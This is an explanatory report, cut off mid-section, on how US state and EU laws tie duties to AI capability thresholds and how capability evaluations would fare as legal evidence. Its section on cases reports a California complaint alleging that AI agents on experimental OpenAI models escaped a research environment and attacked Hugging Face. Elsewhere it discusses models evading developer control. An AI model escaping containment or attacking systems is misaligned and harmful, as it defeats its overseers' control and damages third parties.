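# Testing AI models against capability thresholds in law: reproducible evaluations and evidence that holds up in court

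## Which laws attach duties to what an AI model can do?

An AI model is a program that has learned from a large amount of data how to turn inputs, such as typed questions, into outputs, such as answers or software. Since 2024, the European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place duties on the developers of the most powerful models. Several of those duties depend on whether a model can do certain things, such as help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Developers covered by these laws have to find out whether their models have these abilities, and regulators who doubt a developer's answer need a way to check it.

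California's statute addresses models that provide "expert-level assistance" in creating a biological weapon, but the legislature specified neither a test for this nor a score that counts as expert-level. Suppose a laboratory gives a new model several hundred virology questions, and the model answers 62% of them correctly. One reader could take that score as a warning and another as reassurance, without either misreading the law.

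The laboratory's exercise is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Interpreting the result requires a baseline, which is how well people do on the same questions. A score of 62% would beat practising virologists if they average 40%, but not if they average 90%. The score also depends on elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. A model with a single attempt and no tools may do far worse than the same model with a scaffold, which is software that gives it a search engine, somewhere to run code and time to check its work. A score from weak elicitation shows only that the model can do at least that well.

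A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a law, a code or a company's own policy requires some action, such as tighter security or a delayed release. The same laws also set separate thresholds for computing power and revenue, which are much easier to measure.

### California's definition

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text. Its central term is "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or its storage, use or release of the model, "will materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size. The size is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a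 single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would, if a human did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

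The definition covers both what a model can do and the harm that follows, but an evaluation measures only what the model can do. An evaluator can test whether a model helps with steps in weapons work, or whether it completes a cyberattack alone on a practice network. To get from those results to the Act's threshold of more than 50 people injured, someone has to estimate who would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how many people they would hurt. They also have to judge what "materially contribute" means, because the Act does not define it. If a model saves a trained chemist two days, it has contributed something, but lawyers could argue about whether the contribution was material.

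The second limb covers only a model that acts without meaningful supervision. It seems not to apply when a criminal directs every step of an intrusion and the model is just a very good assistant, however large the damage. A test of how much a model helps human hackers is therefore weak evidence on this limb, and a test of whether the model can carry out an attack by itself is much better evidence.

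The Act also excludes some risks, and one exclusion affects test design. Information that a model outputs does not count if it is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the Act's term for a general model trained on broad data. A quiz whose answers are all in textbooks therefore measures much that the Act excludes. The exclusion gives evaluators a reason to compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet and a library. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to a model that gathers scattered public facts, puts them in order and corrects a beginner's mistakes. The word "form" favours treating such guidance as covered by the Act, since the guidance is not public even though each fact is. A developer could answer that the exclusion applies to information, all of which was already available.

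Any numerical threshold comes from the developer. A "large frontier developer" must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects. The second is "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include the use of outside assessors and the incorporation of national and international standards. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

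In the invented case, then, a company that had set its threshold at 60% would have crossed it and would owe whatever safeguards its framework promised. A company that had set it at 90% would owe nothing further under its framework on the strength of that test. Both would have the same model. The duty to comply has real force, since a published commitment becomes a legal one, but the force attaches to a line that the company drew. (Rules against misleading statements, and the penalties behind them, limit this freedom somewhat.)

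An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. Amendments meant to address opposition merged that definition into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The same amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

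Which duties a developer has, by contrast, depends on numerical thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish basic facts about each release and report serious incidents, but they need not write a framework or define a threshold. So a start-up with little revenue and a very capable model has no duty to decide what "expert-level" means. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

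The Act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine the Act's coverage. The Department must consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under these definitions. The Act does not require a similar review of "expert-level assistance", or require that outsiders be able to verify a finding about it.

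### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's bill text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, with the same exclusions. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require identical.

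The California and New York laws differ slightly. California requires a framework that "describes" how the developer approaches thresholds, while New York requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer handles them. A regulator could use the words "in detail" against a framework that names a threshold without explaining the test behind it, though they are a weak basis for a dispute. New York also excludes loss of share value from property damage. This affects the $1 billion figure, because a cyberattack can cut a listed company's market value by that much in an afternoon while destroying very little. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services administers the law, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with it and pay its costs.

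Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date, but the duties to have a framework and to hire an independent auditor begin a year later. Illinois also requires developers to publish their assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that neither of the other states requires this. The format will make it easier to line up results from several companies, but the results won't be comparable if one company's test is harder than another's.

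### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, uses a different test for the same models. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold is therefore relative and rises as the leading models improve. It is not tied to any particular danger, so a model could qualify by being excellent at translation and mathematics.

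Article 51 provides for assessment of these capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. In practice, classification relies largely on a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer may argue that a model above this threshold exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below it on other criteria. The American state laws provide neither route, so a model below 10^26 operations is outside their frontier laws whatever it can do. The EU rule has no revenue test.

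Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. This goes further than the state laws, which require developers to have an approach to assessment, follow it and publish summaries, because it concerns the quality of the test itself. The article contains no protocol, but it allows developers to rely on a code of practice until a harmonised European standard is available.

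That code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, dates from July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in a process that the Commission organised, and companies choose whether to sign. Its chapter on safety and security lists four risks that every signatory must assess for a model with systemic risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
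- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

For each of these, the signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, though the tiers may also draw on a model's tendencies or on estimates of risk. At least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. Of all the texts considered here, this rule comes nearest to closing the gap between "expert-level assistance" and 62%, because a tier that no one can measure breaches it. But the rule does not specify how to measure the tiers, so two signatories can comply with different tests, baselines and thresholds.

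The Code's list also differs from the American one in substance. It includes harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The state definitions have no separate category for this. A model that defrauded people of more than $1 billion in one incident, with no human supervision, could fall under theft by false pretence. A model that swung an election would normally not count, because the harm is neither an injury nor property damage. The Code is also broader on cyberattacks, since it includes lowering the barriers for human attackers. A developer that sells in both markets may therefore need tests of persuasion, and of help to human hackers, that it would have little reason to run under the American definitions alone.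 *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, found a similar pattern more broadly, with rough consensus on the outlines of regulation but disagreement among countries and states over key definitions and scope.

### A threshold set by the government

The United States has no federal statute of this kind, but an executive order lets officials set the capability threshold themselves. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, determines which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The definition does not use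 computing power or revenue.

The order creates no duty for developers, however. It calls for a voluntary framework under which a company may ask the government whether a model qualifies and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. One clause bars reading the section as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The testing provision covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons, loss of control or manipulation.

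The framework was due by 1 August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials met the deadline, but they did not publish the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them. The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News reported on it again in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

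Classifying a test of hacking ability is reasonable because a public test can leak into training data and its tasks may help attackers. But outside laboratories then cannot repeat the test, and the public cannot tell what crossing the threshold means. The order provides for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but gives neither group a right to see them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on trust in institutions, without verifiable evidence. Much the same objection applies to a secret threshold, whatever its technical quality.

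### Who chooses the number

| Text | What decides coverage | How it describes the capability | Who sets the measurable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 training operations; framework duty only above $500 million in annual revenue | Expert-level weapons assistance; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | The developer, in its framework |
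| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Matching or exceeding the most advanced models | No level for any particular danger; Article 55 refers to standardised protocols |
| EU Code of Practice | Signature by a developer of a model with systemic risk | Four named risks, including harmful manipulation | The developer, in measurable tiers |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary participation | Advanced cyber capabilities | The Director of the National Security Agency, in secret |

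Under the binding laws, coverage depends largely on computing power and, in the American states, also on revenue. The laws describe dangerous capabilities in words, and developers usually set the numerical thresholds. This arrangement is defensible because a company can work out its computing budget and revenue before it trains a model, but can learn what the model can do only by testing it. Models also improve quickly, so a test written into a statute could be useless within a year. California's findings refer to the rapid evolution of the frontier for a similar reason.

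The argument against letting a company choose its own threshold is that the company has the most to lose from a low one. California's findings also support this argument, calling for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because voluntary reports had been neither consistent nor sufficient. The Act makes reporting mandatory and standardises the list of subjects but not the measurements, so two honest companies can report on the same ability in ways that no reader can compare.

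### Will federal law replace the state definitions?

Congress can pre-empt (override) state law with a federal rule, and several proposals in 2026 would have done so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) identifies the draft as the Great American AI Act, compares it with the state laws, and describes its frontier-model rules as the part that matters most to many developers.

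Those rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, in place of a patchwork of state rules. One of the bill's sponsors said coverage would depend on how much a developer invests in AI research and development, which is another quantity an accountant can check.

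A Senate draft went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, again with an override of state AI laws.

None of these proposals had displaced the state laws by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, though they think a federal standard could follow. Developers therefore have to plan for the New York and Illinois laws to take effect on 1 January. The Senate idea would change the most for evaluators. Under the state laws, a disputed score mainly matters to whether a company followed its own framework. If an agency could block the release of an unsafe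 model, the score could become the main evidence for the ban, and the company would have a strong reason to contest how the agency obtained it.

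## Who must prove what, and before which court or authority?

A capability evaluation becomes evidence when someone has to use it to prove something. The burden of proof is the duty to convince the judge or authority, and the standard of proof is how sure that decision-maker must be. Most American civil claims require only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a fact is more likely true than not. Some require clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard but still lower than the criminal one.

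A preponderance is also much less than scientists usually want. Take the invented model that answered 62% of virology questions correctly, and suppose that there were 300 questions and that the developer had set its threshold at 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 56.5% to 67.5%, so a statistician would not rule out a true rate below the threshold. But someone who started with no view either way should now put the odds that the true rate is above 60% at about three to one. That satisfies the civil standard, and it would probably fail the higher one. (The calculation covers only chance in the choice of questions. Bad questions or weak elicitation could distort the score by far more.)

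| Claim | Who must prove it | Standard | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer did not follow its framework (SB 53) | California's Attorney General | More likely than not | Mostly the developer's conduct |
| A developer made a materially false or misleading statement (SB 53) | The Attorney General; probably the developer for good faith and reasonableness | More likely than not | The statement and its basis; capability if the statement was about capability |
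| A developer punished an employee for reporting a danger (SB 53) | The employee, then the developer | More likely than not, then clear and convincing | The employee's grounds and the employer's motive |
| A developer breached the EU AI Act | The European Commission | Precise and consistent evidence, by analogy with competition law | Conduct, and sometimes capability |
| A model caused someone harm | The injured person | More likely than not | Capability, conduct and causation |

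### Claims under California's Act

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalties in SB 53. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer owes up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a forbidden statement or does not comply with its own framework. The Act does not define what counts as one violation, so a company that released three models without a promised test might have committed one violation or three. The Act also sets no standard of proof for these claims, so California's general rule for civil cases should apply, under which each side must prove the facts essential to its own claim or defence by a preponderance of the evidence.

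To establish a breach of the framework, the Attorney General has to prove what the company promised and that it did something else. The framework, the test logs and the release date may be enough evidence. Releasing a model without a promised test breaks the Act even if the model is harmless, and a company that carried out every promised test and safeguard may have complied even if its model is dangerous. But the wording of the promise can make the model's true ability part of the dispute. If the framework requires a safeguard for a model that scores above 60%, the court needs only the score. If it requires the safeguard for a model that "can provide expert-level assistance", both sides will need experts to address whether the model can do so.

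Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The watchdog could not take the claim to court itself, because only the Attorney General can seek penalties under the Act.

The Act also forbids every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large developer also may not make such statements about its compliance with its framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that makes such a statement about catastrophic risk breaks the Act but owes no penalty under it.

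The developer's wording affects how closely a court would have to examine the model. If the developer said "Our model cannot give expert-level help with a biological weapon", the Attorney General could try to prove this false with a better test of the model. The statement "Our tests found no sign of such help" describes only the test results, so it can be true even if the model is dangerous. It may still mislead if the developer allowed the model only one attempt and no tools and did not disclose this.

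The ban has an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed the result of a careless test would meet only the first condition. The Act does not settle who must prove the exception, but California courts usually place that burden on the party relying on it, so the developer would probably bear it. To show that its statement was reasonable, the developer would want evidence that it had tried hard to bring out the model's full ability, used a sensible baseline and followed the good practice of the time. If it had done so, a later discovery that the model could do more would not make the earlier statement unlawful.

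SB 53 specifies standards of proof for whistleblower claims. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many evaluators. If a company fires one of them after she warns the Attorney General that a model poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk, she must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. She needed only reasonable cause to believe what she reported, so an evaluation can support her claim even if a better one later contradicts it.

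### Suits by people who were harmed

The Act does not allow private suits over noncompliance, as the National Law Review notes. But it leaves other legal remedies intact, so an injured person can still sue for negligence or under product liability law. The plaintiff must prove that the developer was careless or supplied a defective product, and that the carelessness or defect caused the injury.

A capability evaluation would be most useful for proving causation, but it would not be enough on its own. Suppose that a criminal consulted a model before a chemical attack. An evaluation could show that the model was able to help with that kind of task, but not that it helped this criminal. To prove that, the plaintiff would need the record of the criminal's conversations with the model. American courts draw the same distinction in cases about toxic substances, where a plaintiff must prove that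 a chemical can cause a disease and then that it caused the illness in question.

An evaluation from before the release could also show that the developer knew of the danger. The quality of the test matters less for that purpose, because a company that saw an alarming score and did nothing is in a weak legal position even if the score later turns out to be too high.

### Will an American court hear the evidence?

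Evidence is admissible if a court will hear it at all, which is decided before anyone considers how much weight to give it. The rules depend on the court. California's Attorney General would normally bring a suit under SB 53 in a California state court, which applies California's rules. A private suit may end up in federal court, often because the parties come from different states, and the federal rules of evidence then apply even to state-law claims.

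A developer's published results are easier to admit as evidence when its opponent offers them. American courts generally admit a party's own statements against that party, usually without first examining the method behind them. An attorney general who quotes a company's transparency report therefore has to establish much less about the report than the company does when it offers the same report to show that its model was safe.

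For most other uses, the side that offers an evaluation needs an expert witness. In federal court, Rule of Evidence 702 requires that side to show that the expert's testimony more likely than not meets four conditions:

- it will help the judge or jury;
- it rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

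A 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" wording. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that many courts had treated these conditions as affecting the weight of evidence rather than its admissibility. A party offering a badly run evaluation now finds it harder to argue that the court should admit it and let the jury weigh its faults.

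Federal courts start with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, when they judge whether a method is reliable. The Court listed several factors and described the inquiry as flexible, so a method can do badly on one and still be admissible. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended judges' duty to screen scientific testimony to cover technical experts too, so a developer could not avoid screening by presenting its evaluation as engineering rather than science.

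One factor is whether the method can be tested and has been. Evaluators can easily repeat a set of virology questions to see whether the score is stable. It is much harder to test whether access to a high-scoring model helps people get closer to making a weapon, because nobody can run that experiment to its end. Evaluators instead use harmless substitutes and argue that these resemble the real task. Tests of hacking do better on this factor because a model can complete a whole attack on a practice network.

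The error rate is probably the weakest point. The maker of a drug test can run it on samples with and without the drug and count the mistakes. There is no similar collection of models that experts agree can or cannot give expert-level help with a biological weapon, so nobody can say how often an evaluation wrongly clears a model. The confidence interval for the 62% score can't supply that rate because it covers only uncertainty about the score on questions of that kind, not about whether a model with that score can give such help.

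*Daubert* also refers to standards for carrying out a method. Since developers largely choose their own protocols, an opposing lawyer would ask why the developer chose that number of attempts, those tools and those marking rules, and whether anyone changed them after seeing results.

Peer review is uneven. Researchers often publish sets of test questions in journals or at conferences, but a model's developer usually publishes the report on that model, on or near release day. Outside reviewers also cannot check questions that the test's designers keep secret.

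The last factor, general acceptance, depends on the claim. Machine-learning researchers widely accept that a benchmark measures performance on its own tasks, but they have no comparable agreement that a particular score amounts to expert-level assistance. A judge might also decide that the relevant field is virology or biosecurity, whose members may view the test differently.

An expert should therefore have little trouble testifying that a model answered 62% of certain questions under stated conditions. Using that result to support an opinion that the model can provide expert-level assistance is much harder. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that judges may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. A developer whose expert wants to testify that a model lacks the capability faces an equally serious problem.

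### New York, Illinois and California

State courts in New York and Illinois follow *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 federal appeals decision that excluded the results of an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, evidence based on a novel scientific method is admissible only if the method is generally accepted in its field. Illinois has written this test into its rules of evidence and requires the side offering an expert opinion to show that acceptance. Illinois courts apply the test to the method rather than the expert's conclusion, and they do not require unanimous acceptance. New York judges also check whether the expert applied an accepted method properly in the case at hand.

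Whether the method is novel depends largely on how broadly a judge describes it. Counting a computer program's correct answers to a set of questions is hardly novel, but the method becomes novel if it includes inferring from that count that the program would materially help someone build a weapon. Its proponent would struggle to show general acceptance of that inference.

One of California's two tests for expert evidence comes from *People v. Kelly* (1976), a case about voiceprint identification, and covers new scientific techniques. It requires general acceptance of the technique, a qualified expert and proof that the tester followed correct procedures in the particular case. The last requirement makes records of the actual test run important, because a sound protocol is not enough without evidence that the laboratory followed it.

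Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), which covers expert opinion more generally, a judge must exclude an opinion if it is speculative, if experts cannot reasonably rely on the material behind it, or if that material does not support the expert's reasoning. The expert in *Sargon* had estimated a small dental-implant company's lost profits at between about $200 million and more than $1 billion by comparing it with the market leaders. California's Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this estimate. An expert who used a model's quiz score to forecast more than 50 deaths would face much the same objection.

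Excluding an evaluation may matter less if there is no jury. The same court held in 2020 that judges, not juries, try the government's claims for civil penalties under California's unfair competition law. If courts treat SB 53 the same way, one judge will decide both whether to admit an evaluation and how much weight to give it.

### Would proposed Rule 707 apply?

Federal rulemakers have also considered proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability conditions of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by a witness who only ran the software.

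The rule is not in force and may never be. After mixed public comments, the Committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it. The Committee's revised draft replaces "machine-generated" evidence with evidence produced by artificial intelligence. It would require notice to the other side and would now normally require an expert to explain the system. Bloomberg Law estimated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ, a group active in civil litigation reform, describes in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* an October symposium scheduled to consider whether the rule is necessary. Law360 has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

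Rule 707 would seldom apply to a capability evaluation. An evaluation is mostly a measurement that people make of an AI model, and if an expert presents it, Rule 702 governs. The model's answers are not expert opinion either, because a party offers them to show what the model produced, not to prove that they are true. Rule 707 could matter when a second model marks the answers and a party offers the marks through a witness who cannot explain the marking. An expert who relies on such a model already has to defend it. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says of AI tools in general that experts must show their tools are reliable, and that the gap in the rules concerns testimony by non-experts.

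The Committee's draft note could still influence judges who apply Rule 702. It directs attention to whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have had access. It also suggests that validation studies with a low error rate can make up for a process nobody can explain, though these are the hardest studies to do for capability evaluations.

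### The European Commission's procedure

In the EU, the Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine itself, and a court gets involved only if the developer challenges the decision. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

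The Commission has to find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The dispute will often be about the developer's conduct, since a developer can breach its duty to run state-of-the-art evaluations regardless of what its model can do. The model's true capability matters when the Commission argues that the model poses a systemic risk or that its safeguards are too weak for its capabilities.

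The Commission can produce its own evidence on that. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 92*, in force since 2 August 2026, it may evaluate a model when the developer's documents are insufficient to assess compliance. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure.

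The Commission first issues a decision that specifies the access it needs and the deadline. It may demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state during a test. This access may be as broad as that of the developer's own employees. Weights are especially useful because evaluators may be able to use them to train the model further and bring out abilities that prompts alone would miss.

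The Commission may also require the developer to disable logging of this access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This helps keep the questions secret and makes it harder for the developer to prepare a model for them. It also leaves the developer without its own record of the test if it later wants to dispute the result.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may submit reasoned objections to an expert.

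In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It may do so on a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning one that appears sound on first examination, and the measures can include keeping a model off the market. The developer has no right to see the Commission's file until it receives preliminary findings, which come later. A single alarming test result could therefore lead to such measures while the developer still knows little about how the evaluators obtained it.

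After receiving the preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting annexes. The Commission may extend the deadline but need not consider anything submitted late. Three weeks is enough time to criticise an evaluation and perhaps to rerun an automated one, but it is very little time to repeat a study with human participants.

The developer receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, with confidential parts removed. As a rule, only outside lawyers, economic advisers and technical experts named by the developer may see the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not pass it on. So an outside expert might be able to study test transcripts that the developer's own engineers cannot see. The right of access does not cover internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, and there could be arguments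 over whether an evaluator's raw data counts as an internal document.

These disputes could concern old models, because the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, including a request for access to a model, restarts this period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

### How EU courts would review the decision

A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The judges have no equivalent of *Daubert* and can generally consider any kind of evidence, but its reliability affects how much weight they give it. In competition cases, the Commission must prove an infringement with precise and consistent evidence, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt. The courts would probably take the same approach to AI fines, but they have not yet applied it to a model evaluation.

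EU judges review the Commission's complex technical assessments for manifest errors rather than substituting their own assessments. This review is stricter than it sounds. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant data and can support the conclusion. The General Court took a similar approach to technical questions in *Microsoft v Commission* (2007). A developer would probably lose if it argued only that another baseline was slightly better, but it would have a much stronger case if the Commission had ignored a failed attempt to reproduce the result.

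The courts have more freedom over the amount of a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act gives them unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they may cancel, reduce or increase one. A judge could accept that a breach occurred but find the evidence of its seriousness too weak to justify the amount.

### Has any case tested an evaluation?

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether an AI capability evaluation is reliable evidence. The closest case is California's suit against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco in mid-November. It followed an investigative subpoena that the California Attorney General announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

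The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state argues that this was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper safeguards or oversight. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a claim under it can draw on breaches of other statutes.

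Florida sued OpenAI earlier in the year. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts, including negligence, product liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General focuses on harm to ChatGPT's users, particularly minors, so the case is less likely to depend on tests for catastrophic capabilities.

The California case might bring capability test results before a court. The state describes the models as able to find new vulnerabilities and carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and it has to connect those abilities to what OpenAI knew before July. OpenAI's own test results would be an obvious source of evidence. High scores would help the state, so OpenAI could argue that its evaluations were a poor guide to what the models would do outside a test.

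## How is a legal phrase turned into something measurable?

An expert witness needs an operational definition to connect a score, such as 62% on virology questions, with the legal phrase "expert-level assistance". An operational definition is a statement of what evaluators measure, how they measure it and which result counts as crossing the threshold. Evaluators make a series of choices to build one, and an opponent can challenge the assumption behind each choice.

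Evaluators start from the legal phrase and describe a scenario in which the harm happens. They look for the step in it that now stops most people who might try to cause that harm. They then choose harmless tasks that stand for this step, decide what to measure on them and pick a baseline. They also set a rule-out score, below which they will conclude that the model lacks the capability. Finally, someone has to decide what follows from the result.

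| Link | Assumption | How an opponent could attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal phrase | Evaluators have read the words as a court would | Offer another reading that the words allow |
| Scenario of harm | The chosen attacker and attack are typical of the danger | Describe a likelier attacker or an easier route to the same harm |
| Step that stops most people | People fail here, and a model could help them past it | Show that they usually fail somewhere else |
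| Tasks | Success on a harmless task goes with success on the real step | Find people who do well on the tasks and badly in a laboratory |
| Measured quantity | The number captures the help that matters | Measure something else, such as time saved, and get another result |
| Baseline | The comparison group had what people would otherwise have | Show that the group had too little time, skill or information, or too much |
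| Rule-out score | A model with the capability would score above it | Show that a capable model could score below it |
| Decision | The result justifies the response | Point to evidence the developer ignored, or to a line that moved after the test |

Small doubts about each assumption add up. If a judge thought that each of the eight assumptions was 90% likely to be right, and that they were independent, the chance that all eight were right would be about 43%, which is less than a civil claim requires. The conclusion could still be true if one assumption were wrong, but the test would then be poor evidence for it. Adding more questions to the test does not reduce these doubts, because it only makes the score more precise.

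### Working through "expert-level assistance"

California's SB 53 refers to expert-level assistance in "the creation or release" of a biological weapon but does not specify which kind of expert it means. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, takes the expert to be someone with a relevant PhD and experience explaining complex technical subjects to non-experts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a higher weapons threshold that refers to world-leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. A model could match the PhD-level explainer and still fall far short of these specialists. The word "expert" fits both, though most readers would probably think of someone closer to the explainer.

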